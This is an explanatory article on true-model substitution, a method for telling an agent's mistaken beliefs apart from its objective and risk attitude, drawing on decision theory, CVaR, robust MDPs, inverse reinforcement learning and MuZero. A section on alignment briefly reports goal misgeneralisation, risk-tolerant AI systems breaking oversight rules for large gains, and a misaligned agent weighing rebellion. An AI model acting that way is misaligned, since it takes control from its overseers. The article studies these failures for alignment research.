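# Replacing a learned agent's environment model with the true one to separate mistaken beliefs from its objective and risk attitude

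## What does it mean to hold an agent's beliefs fixed?

A planning agent is a computer program that chooses its actions by predicting what each one would lead to and comparing the results. Chess programs and some robot controllers work this way. Such an agent can choose badly because its predictions are wrong, because it pursues something other than what its designers wanted, or because it ranks uncertain outcomes differently than they would. To hold the agent's beliefs fixed, an experimenter replaces its predictions about the world with the true ones, leaves the rest of the agent unchanged, and observes what it does. This procedure, called true-model substitution, rules out mistaken predictions as the explanation for any bad choices that remain.

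Holding an agent's beliefs fixed is necessary because a bad action reveals little about its cause. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent may have misjudged the state it is in, may prefer the wrong outcome, or may hold the right information and fail to act on it. These failures can look alike from outside, and each needs a different fix.

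### The parts of a planning agent

Suppose a robot carrying parcels around a building must choose between a long corridor and a shortcut through a door that may be shut. Its state estimate is its best guess about the present situation, including where it is and what it is carrying. Its environment model (also called a dynamics, transition or world model) predicts what follows an action, for example that the door will be open seven times in ten. The agent's beliefs include both of these, along with any other probability or prediction about the world on which its choice depends.

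The reward function assigns a number to each outcome, say plus ten for a delivery and minus one for every minute on the way. Together with the discount rate, which sets how much less a later reward counts than an earlier one, it makes up the agent's objective. Two routes can both take eight minutes on average while one of them varies between four and twenty, and an agent's risk attitude is how such variation affects its ranking of options. *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) follows the standard usage, in which a risk-neutral agent considers only the average. A risk-averse agent gives up some average reward for certainty, and a risk-seeking agent gives up some for a chance at the better outcome.

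The planner uses all this to choose an action. A common planner is tree search, which tries out sequences of actions inside the environment model. Trying every sequence is rarely possible, because the computation needed for a full search $d$ steps deep grows like $(SA)^d$, where $S$ is the number of states and $A$ the number of actions (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*). Practical agents therefore also learn a value function and a policy prior. The value function estimates the future reward obtainable from a state, so that the search can stop early. The policy prior is a guess at good actions that steers the search towards a few branches. The value function is hard to classify because its predictions of future reward depend on both the agent's beliefs about the world and its objective.

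### The best policy, and the distance from it

Nobody can say that an agent has departed from the best choice without knowing what the best choice was. The usual formal setting for this is the Markov decision process, or MDP. The agent is in some state and takes an action, chance decides the next state, a reward arrives, and the cycle repeats. "Markov" means that the chances of the next state depend only on the present state and action, with no memory of earlier ones. In symbols an MDP is a list of five things, $(S, A, P, R, \gamma)$:

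- $S$, the set of states, and $A$, the set of actions;
- $P(s' \mid s, a)$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$;
- $R(s, a, s')$, the reward for that step;
- $\gamma$, a discount factor between 0 and 1, by which a reward $t$ steps away counts $\gamma^t$ times its face value.

In Murphy's example, with $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17.

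The probabilities $P$ are the true model. A planning agent has its own version, $\hat{P}$, and true-model substitution replaces $\hat{P}$ with $P$. Not every agent has a $\hat{P}$ to replace. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) contrasts an agent that only acts in its environment and observes the results with one that has learned an internal model of the dynamics and can simulate sequences before acting. An agent built on a language model may have no separate model to replace, in which case the nearest equivalent is to state the true probability in its instructions.

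A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives, for every state, the probability of taking each action. Its value from a starting state is the discounted reward it collects on average,

$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t \;\middle|\; s_0 = s\right],$$

and the optimal policy $\pi^*$ is the one with the highest value, averaged over the states in which the agent might start. Regret is the expected reward that an agent loses by acting as it does rather than optimally:

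$$\text{Regret}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s_0}\left[V_{\pi^*}(s_0) - V_\pi(s_0)\right].$$

Both values are calculated from the true probabilities $P$, whatever the agent believes. The definition also makes risk neutrality the standard by convention, because the optimal policy maximises an average. Any other risk attitude therefore counts as a deviation, whether or not anyone objects to it.

When the states are few enough to list, and $P$ and $R$ are available, dynamic programming finds $\pi^*$ exactly by computing each state's value from the values of the states that can follow it. The test therefore belongs in small artificial worlds, such as the nine-by-nine grid with a key, a locked door and a goal that Okcu and colleagues use. The grid has 142 valid states, and a planning program can compute the optimal move in every one. Without $\pi^*$ as a benchmark, we could not identify deviations to explain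 or tell whether a change in behaviour after the substitution was an improvement.

### A sure 50, or a chance at 100

In the simplest useful example, an agent chooses once between a sure 50 and a gamble that pays 100 with probability $p$ and otherwise nothing. The agent's decision threshold is the probability of success above which it gambles. The gamble pays $100p$ on average, so an agent that maximises its average payoff has a threshold of 0.5.

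Suppose an experimenter offers the choice at many values of $p$ and finds that the agent gambles only when $p$ is above 0.6. At $p = 0.55$, it takes 50 instead of a gamble worth 55, a regret of 5. If every value of $p$ from 0 to 1 comes up equally often, the regret averages half a point per choice, and all of it comes from values between 0.5 and 0.6.

One explanation is that the agent misjudges $p$. If its estimate $\hat{p}$ always falls 0.1 short of the truth, then a perfectly risk-neutral agent, waiting for $\hat{p}$ to pass 0.5, will start to gamble when the true $p$ passes 0.6. The other explanation is that it judges $p$ correctly and dislikes risk. A standard way to write a dislike of risk replaces each payoff $x$ with a utility

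$$u(x) = -e^{-\alpha x},$$

where a larger $\alpha$ means more aversion. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, use this form to specify the agents they train. Such an agent gambles when $p\,u(100) + (1-p)\,u(0)$ exceeds $u(50)$, which after some rearrangement gives the threshold

$$p > \frac{1}{1 + e^{-50\alpha}}.$$

An $\alpha$ of about 0.0081 puts the threshold at 0.6. Dhoot and colleagues chose 0.01 per dollar, which would put it at about 0.62. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) identifies beliefs about the unknown state and preferences over outcomes as the two inputs to any choice that maximises expected utility, and the two explanations correspond to these inputs. Both explanations produce the same choices at every $p$ in this example, and the same problem arises in general.

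The test is to replace the agent's own estimate with the true $p$, change nothing else, and offer the same choices again. If the threshold moves to 0.5, the estimate was the problem. If it stays at 0.6, the agent requires better odds even when it has the correct ones.

Real results need not be so clean. The departure that is still there after the substitution is the remaining deviation, and it can take any size:

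| Deviation | Threshold with own estimate | Threshold with true $p$ | Remaining deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanishes | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Shrinks | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Persists | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Grows | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

A deviation that shrinks after the substitution suggests that the agent's estimate caused part of the original gap and something else caused the rest. The deviation can also easily grow. For example, an agent that requires a 0.7 chance of winning but overestimates every chance by 0.1 will gamble when the true chance is at least 0.6. With the true model, its threshold rises to 0.7, further from 0.5, because its optimism no longer offsets its caution. Two such errors can also cancel exactly and leave the threshold at 0.5, so good behaviour before the substitution does not prove that the agent's beliefs were accurate.

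This assumes that an experimenter can change an agent's beliefs without changing anything else in the agent, and that nothing else in the agent still relies on the old beliefs. These assumptions look safe when $p$ is a single number that the agent uses in a comparison. They look less safe when the agent has learned from experience to value such gambles at about 45 and uses that figure instead of calculating $100p$. Giving this agent the true $p$ would not change its choices, and it would be wrong to conclude from this that the agent dislikes risk.

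### AlphaZero and MuZero

Two game-playing programs from DeepMind illustrate the component being replaced, the environment model. AlphaZero, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, is given the rules of the game, so it can work out exactly what position a move leads to, whether the game is over and who has won. Before each move it runs a tree search, with 800 simulated lines of play per move during training. Each simulation starts from the current position and favours moves with a high estimated value, a high prior probability and few visits so far. When a simulation reaches a new position, a neural network supplies prior probabilities for the next moves and a value for the position, and the search averages that value into its estimates for the moves that led there. In matches the program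 plays the most visited move.

AlphaZero's objective is the expected result, with a win counting +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. Its predecessor AlphaGo Zero maximised the probability of winning, which is enough if every game ends in a win or a loss. Chess also allows draws, so the two objectives can favour different moves. AlphaZero's objective favours a line that either wins or loses over a certain draw only when the chance of winning is above one half, the same threshold as in the sure-50 gamble. An agent that counted only wins would take the risky line at any odds, even if it knew the rules perfectly.

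MuZero keeps AlphaZero's tree search but replaces the game rules inside it with a learned network. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes the three functions it learns. The first turns the program's observations into a hidden state, a list of numbers that represents the position. The second, the environment model, takes a hidden state and a possible action and returns the next hidden state and the immediate reward. The third takes a hidden state and returns a policy prior and a value. AlphaZero's search used the rules to move from one position to the next, list the legal moves, and recognise the end of a game. MuZero uses the learned network for all three, except that it still checks which moves are legal in the actual current position.

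True-model substitution in MuZero would mean putting the real rules in those places and keeping everything else MuZero has learned. AlphaZero is a separately trained program with its own value function and policy prior, not MuZero with the real rules substituted, so a match between the two compares whole agents. MuZero's beliefs are also harder to separate from its objective than the word "component" suggests. Murphy notes that designers can train an environment model on data that contains no rewards and then plan with it for any reward function. In such an agent, beliefs and objective are separate by construction. MuZero's model learns by predicting rewards, values and good moves, so its objective shapes its beliefs, and its hidden states need not match real positions.

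An experimenter can vary the planner on its own. In *Finding the Time to Think*, Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026) ran AlphaZero-style agents with different amounts of search and found that play in Pac-Man, Tetris and the board game Hex improved with more simulations. An agent that searches too little can therefore fall short of the optimal policy even with true beliefs and the right objective, and that shortfall can also remain after its environment model is replaced with the true one.

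### Why the answer matters for alignment

In AI alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue what their developers and users intend, mistaken beliefs and wrong objectives need different remedies. Better data may correct a mistaken belief. But a wrong objective can persist in an agent that knows all the facts, and more accurate predictions may only make the agent better at pursuing it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin which was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. The report classes this as a misgeneralised goal, meaning that the agent learned the wrong objective in training. However, an agent that wanted the coin and expected it to be in its usual place would take the same route. If both agents were given the coin's true position, only the one that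 wanted the coin should change course.

Risk attitudes can also persist under full information. Mikaelson and colleagues count an agent as misaligned with its users when it takes more or less risk on their behalf than their goals call for. They add that a risk-tolerant system may be willing to break the rules of its oversight if the possible gain is large enough. Dhoot and colleagues trained language models toward the opposite disposition and made them substantially more risk-averse. One of their test questions offers a choice between an 86% chance of gaining $28,000 with a 14% chance of losing $70,000, and a 78% chance of gaining $890,000 with a 22% chance of losing $70,000. The second option is worth more than forty times as much on average, but a model with the target disposition would still choose the first because the chance of loss is smaller. The question gives every probability, so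 this choice would not reflect mistaken beliefs about the odds. The designers consider the disposition desirable because they hope that a misaligned but risk-averse agent would accept a modest payment to cooperate with humans rather than gamble on rebellion.

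## Why can behaviour alone fail to tell a mistaken belief from a risk attitude?

Many forms of risk aversion are mathematically equivalent to maximising the average payoff under pessimistic probabilities. An observer who sees only an agent's choices can therefore describe the agent as either cautious with correct beliefs or risk-neutral with overly pessimistic ones. A richer set of choices can sometimes distinguish the two, but every method for doing so relies on assumptions that the observer cannot confirm from the choices.

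### The worst 80%

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average of a chosen share of outcomes, counted from the worst. An agent that applies it at the 80% level averages the worst 80% of outcomes and ignores the best 20%. At 100%, CVaR is the ordinary average. As the share shrinks towards zero, the agent becomes more cautious and CVaR approaches the worst possible outcome. In *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015) recommend it for controlling events that are rare but potentially disastrous.

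Suppose that such an agent faces the earlier choice between a sure 50 and a chance $p$ of winning 100. Failures make up a share $1-p$ of the outcomes. As long as $p$ is at least 0.2, all of them fall within the worst 80%, and wins fill the remaining $p - 0.2$. The gamble is therefore worth

$$\frac{100\,(p - 0.2)}{0.8},$$

which reaches 50 when $p$ is 0.6. An agent with perfectly accurate probabilities will turn down the gamble at every $p$ below that.

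A second agent maximises its average payoff, but when the true chance of success is $p$, it believes the chance is $(p-0.2)/0.8$, or zero if $p$ is below 0.2. For example, it believes 0.5 when the truth is 0.6, and 0.875 when the truth is 0.9. It values the gamble at 100 times its belief, which equals the first agent's value for the gamble. The two agents therefore make the same choice at every $p$, whether the sure amount is 50 or any other number.

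Changing the stakes does not separate the mistaken agent from the CVaR agent either, although it would expose some other kinds of caution. The agent with exponential utility in the previous section also had a threshold of 0.6. Its threshold falls to about 0.51 when it chooses between a sure 5 and a chance at 10, and rises to about 0.98 when it chooses between a sure 500 and a chance at 1,000. A mistaken belief about the odds should not depend on the size of the prize, so this pattern would point to a risk attitude. The CVaR agent's threshold, like the mistaken agent's, stays at 0.6 whatever the scale.

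### Caution as a set of pessimistic probabilities

CVaR is a coherent risk measure, a way of scoring uncertain payoffs that meets four conditions, which Grand-Clément (2026) lists in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a tutorial on planning with uncertain models. A payoff that is at least as good in every case never gets a lower score. Adding a sure amount to every outcome raises the score by that amount. Doubling every payoff doubles the score. A blend of two payoffs scores at least as high as the same blend of their separate scores, so diversifying never hurts.

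When the number of outcomes is finite, every coherent risk measure $\rho$ has a set $\mathcal{Q}$ of probability distributions such that

$$\rho(X) = \min_{P' \in \mathcal{Q}} \mathbb{E}_{P'}[X].$$

The agent's score for an uncertain payoff $X$ is the lowest average of $X$ under any distribution in the set. Mathematicians call this the dual representation. For CVaR at level $\lambda$, the set contains every distribution that gives each outcome at most $1/\lambda$ times its true probability. At the 80% level, the multiplier is 1.25. If the true chance of failure is 0.4, the worst-case distribution in the set raises it to 0.5, and the gamble is worth 50, as before.

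The exponential utility agent is not coherent, because doubling its payoffs does not double its score. A looser version of the result still covers it. Any distribution is then allowed, but the score includes a penalty that grows with the distance from the true one:

$$-\frac{1}{\alpha}\log \mathbb{E}_P\!\left[e^{-\alpha X}\right] = \min_{P'} \left\{ \mathbb{E}_{P'}[X] + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathrm{KL}(P', P) \right\}.$$

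The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. For the agent whose threshold is 0.6, the worst case at $p = 0.6$ is a success probability of 0.4. This gives an average of 40, and the penalty adds 10, which brings the total to 50, so the agent is indifferent between the gamble and a sure 50.

The dual representation takes a minimum over a set of distributions, and the worst distribution can change with the payoff, so a single mistaken belief cannot always reproduce a cautious agent's choices. In the sure-50 example, the worst distribution is always the one that makes failure as likely as the set allows, so a single false belief can reproduce all of the agent's choices.

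### Many decisions in a row

The equivalence extends to sequences of decisions, which planning agents usually make. Here the counterpart of the set of pessimistic distributions is a robust decision process, an MDP in which the agent considers a range of possible transition probabilities and picks the policy with the best average outcome under the worst of them. Engineers use it when they do not fully trust their model. Chow and colleagues credit Osogami with an early link between risk measures and robust decision processes. An agent that applies a coherent risk measure afresh at every step is equivalent to a robust agent whose imagined adversary can choose the worst probabilities at each step independently of the other steps.

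Suppose a robot has two attempts at opening a door, each with an even chance of success, and earns 100 unless both fail. The true chance of two failures is 0.25, so the task is worth 75 on average. If the robot applies 80% CVaR at each step, the adversary can raise each chance of failure from 0.5 to 0.625. The chance of two failures is then about 0.39, and the robot values the task at about 61. A risk-neutral robot that believed each attempt had a 0.625 chance of failure would value the task the same.

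If the robot instead applies CVaR once, to its final total, the adversary can raise the probability of any complete sequence of events by a factor of at most 1.25. Two failures then have a probability of at most 0.3125, and the task is worth 68.75. Chow and colleagues proved the general version, stated in terms of costs. They let an adversary multiply the transition probabilities at every step, but the product of the multipliers along any path cannot exceed a budget $\eta$, which prevents the adversary from making the worst outcome happen every time. The worst-case average cost then equals the CVaR of the total cost at level $1/\eta$.

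A false belief that imitates this second robot may have to differ from an ordinary environment model, which predicts the next state from the present state and action alone. Grand-Clément shows that the distorted probabilities can depend on the entire history. Similarly, the planning algorithm of Chow and colleagues tracks a confidence level along with the state and updates that level according to how events have turned out. An agent that acts differently in the same state after good luck than after bad luck therefore does not fit a fixed false model, though it could still have beliefs that it revises as it goes.

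The tutorial derives these links for a fixed policy, which leaves open whether the cautious agent and the pessimistic one would choose the same policy. Zhang, Hu and Li (2023), in *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs*, answer this for a step-by-step definition of risk that differs slightly from the classical one. They prove that the risk-sensitive and robust problems have the same optimal values, and that the worst-case transition probabilities in each state are

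$$\hat{P}^*_{s,a} = \arg\min_{\hat{P}} \left[ D(\hat{P}, P_{s,a}) + \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \hat{P}}\, V^*(s') \right],$$

where $D$ is the penalty for departing from the true probabilities and $V^*$ is the optimal value function. These probabilities do not change over time or depend on history. If $D$ is a hard limit, zero inside an allowed range and infinite outside it, then a risk-neutral agent that simply believed $\hat{P}^*$ would compute the same values and could follow the same policy. With the classical definition, the allowed range generally depends on the policy that the agent follows, so the match with a standard robust process is weaker.

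Changing the rewards may help distinguish caution from a mistaken belief. The worst-case probabilities in the formula depend on $V^*$, which depends on the rewards, so the cautious agent's distorted probabilities will change if the experimenter rewards something else. A robot that is wrong about how often a door opens should remain wrong in the same way.

### Betting on failure

The simplest way to change the rewards is to offer the reverse bet, which pays 100 if the gamble fails and nothing if it succeeds. Suppose the true chance of success is 0.6, so the reverse bet wins with probability 0.4. Both agents valued the original bet at 50. The CVaR agent values the reverse bet at $100(0.4-0.2)/0.8 = 25$, while the mistaken agent, which believes that success and failure are equally likely, values it at 50. If the experimenter offers a choice between the reverse bet and a sure 40, the CVaR agent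 will take the 40 and the mistaken agent will bet.

A risk-neutral agent's values for the two bets must add up to 100, whatever it believes, because its probabilities for success and failure add up to 1. The CVaR agent's values add up to 75. It inflates the chance of failure when it considers the original bet and the chance of success when it considers the reverse bet, so no single belief can account for both values.

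The two values together can even identify an agent that is both mistaken and cautious, provided that the experimenter is right to assume the CVaR form. Their sum reveals how cautious the agent is, and the difference between them then reveals what it believes:

| Agent, when the true chance of success is 0.6 | Value of the bet on success | Value of the reverse bet |
|---|---|---|
| Correct belief, risk-neutral | 60 | 40 |
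| Correct belief, 80% CVaR | 50 | 25 |
| Believes 0.5, risk-neutral | 50 | 50 |
| Believes 0.5, 80% CVaR | 37.5 | 37.5 |

Asking this one extra question solves the problem only if 100 is worth as much to the agent after a success as after a failure.

### When a payoff is worth more in one state than another

Suppose a risk-neutral agent knows that the chance of success is 0.6 but values money 1.5 times as much after a failure as after a success. In its own terms, the original bet is worth $0.6 \times 100 = 60$, the reverse bet is worth $0.4 \times 1.5 \times 100 = 60$, and a sure 50 is worth $0.6 \times 50 + 0.4 \times 1.5 \times 50 = 60$. The agent will therefore swap either bet for a sure 50, just like the agent that mistakenly believes the odds are even. No other bet on success or failure will distinguish the two agents.

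Economists call this state-dependent utility. Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, gives the general argument. Let $\mu(s)$ be an agent's probability for state $s$ and $u_s$ its utility for payoffs in that state. Choose any other probabilities $\tilde{\mu}$ that rule out no state, and rescale the utilities to compensate:

$$\tilde{u}_s = \frac{\mu(s)}{\tilde{\mu}(s)}\,u_s.$$

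The product of probability and utility is unchanged in every state, so the expected utility of every option is too. An observer with a complete record of the agent's choices among bets could not tell $\mu$ from $\tilde{\mu}$.

In Tsakas's example, a man is paralysed by a disease, and his wife privately puts his chance of recovery within a year at 10%. An insurer offers her a policy that pays $100,000 if he remains paralysed, and she will pay at most $10,000 for it. An analyst who assumes that a dollar is worth the same to her whether or not he recovers will conclude that she puts his chance of recovery at 90%. But her actual belief of 10% fits the same choice if a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her when he has recovered and they can spend it together.

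Decision theorists have long studied this problem, including Drèze in 1961 and Fishburn in 1973. Leonard Savage, whose theory infers probabilities from choices, discussed it in letters with Robert Aumann and admitted that "the problem is serious". Some theorists have replied that it hardly matters, since every rescaled description predicts the same choices. Tsakas objects that people often want to know someone's belief for another purpose. For example, an employer deciding whether to extend the husband's contract wants his wife's real estimate. The reply is also of little help to someone testing an AI agent, because the rescaled descriptions predict different behaviour once the agent's beliefs change, as they do in true-model substitution. The standard MDP reward $R(s, a, s')$ already allows state-dependence in a planning agent, since it can depend on the state that an action leads to.

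An experimenter can solve this problem by finding the right extra questions to ask. Tsakas proposes adding a second uncertain event that doesn't matter to the agent once the first has been settled. Suppose the husband has an even chance of receiving a new drug or a placebo in a trial. Once his wife knows whether he has recovered, she has no reason to value money differently depending on which he took. Her bets on which he took, conditional on his recovery or continued paralysis, therefore reveal her probabilities in the usual way. If she puts the chance that he had the placebo at 25% given recovery and 56.25% given paralysis, her overall probability of recovery must be 20% for the weighted average to equal the known 50%. By Bayes' rule, her probability of recovery without the drug is 10%.

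*Identification of misreported beliefs* (Tsakas, 2021) presents a less demanding method that finds only the direction of an error in a reported probability, not its size. The experimenter first elicits a probability for some event by offering a better chance at a prize for a more accurate report. The agent then chooses between two coin tosses. The first delivers either both the prize and an action that makes the event more likely, or neither. The second delivers exactly one of the two. Preferring the first toss shows that the reported probability was too high, and preferring the second shows that it was too low. Both methods assume that the agent does not care about certain things, and no choice among ordinary bets can test that assumption.

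### Inferring beliefs and rewards together

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's reward function from its behaviour, have approached the same problem statistically. Their standard methods assume that the agent knows how its environment works and acts optimally apart from random errors, so any systematic mistake looks like a preference.

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) dropped this assumption and inferred preferences, beliefs and biases jointly. They described each possible agent by its utilities, its prior beliefs, how steeply it discounts the future, whether it foresees its own changes of mind, and how noisy its choices are. They gave every value within set bounds the same prior probability, and used Bayes' rule to find which combinations best explained an agent's path through a small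 grid of restaurants. In one scene, the agent takes the long way round to a vegetarian cafe. It may be avoiding a donut shop on the shorter route because it expects to give in to temptation, or it may have been heading for a noodle shop without knowing it was closed.

The model assigns a probability to each explanation, and people's judgements were similar. When 71 participants wrote their own explanations for one of two such scenes, their three most common types were also the model's top three, with false beliefs and simple preferences ranked above temptation. In another experiment, 50 participants saw an agent choose the donut shop twice and the cafe once. Of these, 54% inferred that it preferred the cafe, and the model gave this a probability of 0.59. The model's inferences roughly match people's, but the scenes had no real agent with a true preference to check against, so the results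 cannot show that either is right. Evans and colleagues call for a better standard than human judgement.

A more direct approach is to fix the rewards and infer only the beliefs. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, watched people perform tasks with known goals and looked for the environment model under which their actions would have been nearly optimal. Even with the goal known, one task was not enough, because a model in which every action leads straight to the goal explains any behaviour. Using several tasks with different goals rules this out by the same principle as the reverse bet, since a single set of beliefs must then account for the behaviour in all of them.

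In tests on simulated users whose beliefs the researchers knew, the method recovered those beliefs more accurately as the number of tasks grew. The researchers then successfully used the recovered beliefs to infer unknown rewards. A competing method that estimated beliefs and rewards at the same time did better than chance but much worse than this two-stage procedure.

Reddy and colleagues also asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing site. The players often crashed, apparently because they underestimated gravity, and the method inferred that they expected the game to run more slowly than it did. The program then translated each player's commands into the actions that would produce the results the player seemed to expect. This help significantly increased the players' rate of successful landings. The improvement suggests that the inferred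 beliefs were close enough to be useful, but the players' real beliefs were unknown. The researchers acknowledge that people may instead know how the world works but plan with a simplified version because it takes less effort.

The method needs known rewards to infer the agent's beliefs, but when the agent's objective is in doubt, the rewards are what the experimenter wants to find out. Working from a rough guess about the beliefs instead may not be safe. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that the inferred reward can be badly wrong if the transition probabilities the analyst assumes differ at all from those the agent uses. Their result covers the three most common models of behaviour in the field.

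Suppose the analyst assumes that an action succeeds with probability 0.6. Adding 4,000 points to the reward for success and subtracting 6,000 from the reward for failure leaves the action's average reward unchanged, so the analyst can't use behaviour to choose between the two reward functions. But if the agent actually used 0.61, the same change would raise the average by 100 points. Scaling up both changes in the same proportion would increase this error without limit. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the reward functions under consideration might avoid this worst case, provided that the true one is still included.

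Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, separate goals from beliefs by asking a different kind of question. They show a person two short sequences of states and actions and ask which is better. They assume that the person scores each sequence by its bootstrapped return,

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_T),$$

the reward collected along the way plus the person's estimate of what will follow from the final state. Beliefs about the environment enter only through $V$. Two sequences that end in the same state have the same $V(s_T)$, so a choice between them depends only on $r$. The estimate $V$ can be entirely wrong without affecting what the choices reveal about the person's goals.

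The method was tested on two simulated people who both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid. One of them wrongly believed that the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side, and so placed a high value on all the corners. Their choices differed, but the method recovered the same reward function from each. It needed about 15,000 choices to recover the function accurately when no two sequences ended in the same state. Comparing sequences with the same ending made learning faster.

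This is the strongest of the positive results because it works even when the beliefs are wrong and unknown. But one of its axioms requires the person's preferences over uncertain futures to follow the expected sum of some reward function. A CVaR agent violates this axiom. The method therefore distinguishes a goal from a mistaken belief by ruling out the kind of risk attitude that the reverse bet was meant to detect. It also requires the subject to answer thousands of comparisons according to its real preferences, which is a strong assumption about an agent whose objective is in doubt.

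### Why the simplest explanation may not be the right one

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that when several explanations fit an agent's behaviour equally well, choosing the simplest is not enough to identify the right one. They divide an agent into a reward function and a "planner", which they define broadly as everything that turns the reward function into behaviour, including false beliefs and biases. They assume that the observer knows the agent's policy perfectly and has no other information.

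The first theorem in "Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" is that any reward function is compatible with any policy, because for any reward there is a planner that ignores it and produces the observed behaviour. Observing the agent for longer cannot help, since the theorem holds even when the observer knows everything the agent would do.

They then measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together. Some absurd descriptions are among the shortest. One says that the agent wants nothing and that its planner is a list of its actions. Another gives the agent one point of reward for whatever it does, with a planner that takes the most immediate reward. These descriptions are short because any correct description has to contain enough information to reproduce the policy, and they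 contain hardly anything more. In the sure-50 example, "it wants to do exactly what it does" needs neither a theory of risk nor a mistaken probability.

A sensible description of an agent also has an opposite of nearly the same length. An agent that competently pursues some reward behaves identically to one that has the opposite reward and just as systematically chooses what it likes least. Turning one description into the other takes only two minus signs, so an observer cannot use simplicity to tell whether an agent likes or hates the outcomes it brings about.

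The weaker step in the argument is the claim that the sensible description is substantially longer than the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann need this claim to conclude that simplicity favours the absurd descriptions. They offer it as a conjecture, supported by the intricacy of human biases, disagreement among people about what is rational, and the long failure to find a simple formula for human preferences. The conjecture seems plausible for people, but it is less clear for a small artificial agent, whose designers may have written a short program with a separate reward function and planner. The length of a description also depends on the programming language, and the proofs assume a language in which the conversions between descriptions are short. Even if the conjecture is false, the mirror image remains about as simple as the original.

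An observer therefore has to make assumptions about what agents tend to want or how they tend to go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and point out that people must share many of them, since they often agree about one another's motives. The statistical methods rely on them too. Evans and colleagues specify which biases an agent can have, and Reddy and colleagues assume that people act almost optimally given their beliefs. Such assumptions may well be reasonable. The theorems show only that an observer cannot derive them from behaviour alone. An observer of a person may have little besides behaviour and these assumptions to work with, but an experimenter can examine and change the parts of an artificial agent.

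### People who learn the odds by sampling

Psychologists have run into the same ambiguity in people. When an experimenter states the probabilities in a gamble, people tend to choose as though rare outcomes were more likely than they are. When people instead learn about the gamble by drawing from it repeatedly, they seem to give rare outcomes too little weight. This difference, called the description–experience gap, looked at first like evidence that people weigh the same risks differently depending on how they learn about them.

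Fox and Hadar (2006) found a simpler explanation for the gap, tracing it almost entirely to the unrepresentative samples that participants had seen. Someone who draws seven times from an option with a 10% chance of a rare outcome has about a 48% chance of never seeing that outcome. If this person then chooses as though the outcome cannot happen, the cause may be a mistaken belief, formed sensibly from a small sample.

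Later experimenters controlled for this by matching the probabilities they described to the frequencies that people experienced. They often still found a gap, though a smaller one, so sampling error seems to explain much of the original effect but perhaps not all of it. The remaining gap is hard to interpret because people who have seen the right frequencies may still hold mistaken beliefs about them. They may forget some draws or give too much weight to the latest ones, and the resulting choices could again look like a risk attitude.

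## How is the true model put in place of the learned one?

An experimenter can overwrite a planning agent's learned odds with the true ones, unlike the odds in a person's memory, because they are stored in a program. How much work this takes depends on how the agent stores its predictions and how many of its other parts have learned from them.

### Four kinds of agent

The table shows what the experimenter replaces and what stays frozen in four common kinds of agent. Learned parts that mix beliefs with objectives also stay in place, so old beliefs can still affect the agent's decisions after the replacement.

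| Agent | Replaced | Frozen | Where old beliefs can remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability estimate with a threshold rule | The estimate | Payoffs, utility and threshold | A threshold learned from past results |
| Table of transition probabilities | Every row of the table | Rewards, discount rate, planning procedure | Stored state values and average rewards |
| Neural dynamics model with model predictive control | The predicted next state | Reward function, planning horizon, planner settings | A value estimate at the end of the plan |
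| Tree search in a learned hidden space | Transitions, legal moves, end of the game | Search rule, number of simulations, predicted rewards | Encoder, value function, policy prior |

The simplest case is an agent that compares one probability with fixed thresholds. *Bellman Language Models* (Vatsa and Eiers, 2026) describes a program that decides what to do when an automated software test fails at Mozilla. The cause may be a real fault in the newest code or a test that sometimes fails for no good reason. Asking a developer to look takes fifteen minutes, ignoring a real fault wastes two hours, and undoing a sound code change wastes one. If $b$ is the probability of a real fault, ignoring the failure wastes $2b$ hours on average and undoing the change wastes $1-b$. To lose the least time on average, the program should ignore the failure when $b$ is below 0.125, undo the change when $b$ is above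 0.75, and ask a developer in between. Replacing the learned model with the true one changes $b$ but leaves these times and thresholds the same.

An error in $b$ has an effect only if it moves the estimate across a threshold, which sometimes happened in this program. When the program was most confident of a real fault, it was right 72% of the time, just short of the 75% needed to justify undoing the change. Nobody knows the true probability for a real test failure, so Vatsa and Eiers instead calibrated the program's beliefs against recorded outcomes. The average cost fell from $16.18 to $14.16 per failure.

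An agent with a transition table stores one row for each pair of state and action, listing the probability of every possible next state. For the grid world of Okcu and colleagues, with 142 states and four actions, the table would have 568 rows. The experimenter overwrites the rows with the true probabilities and then makes the agent plan again with its own procedure, rewards and discount rate. Without replanning, the new table may not change the agent's behavior, because such agents often compute their state values once and look them up afterwards.

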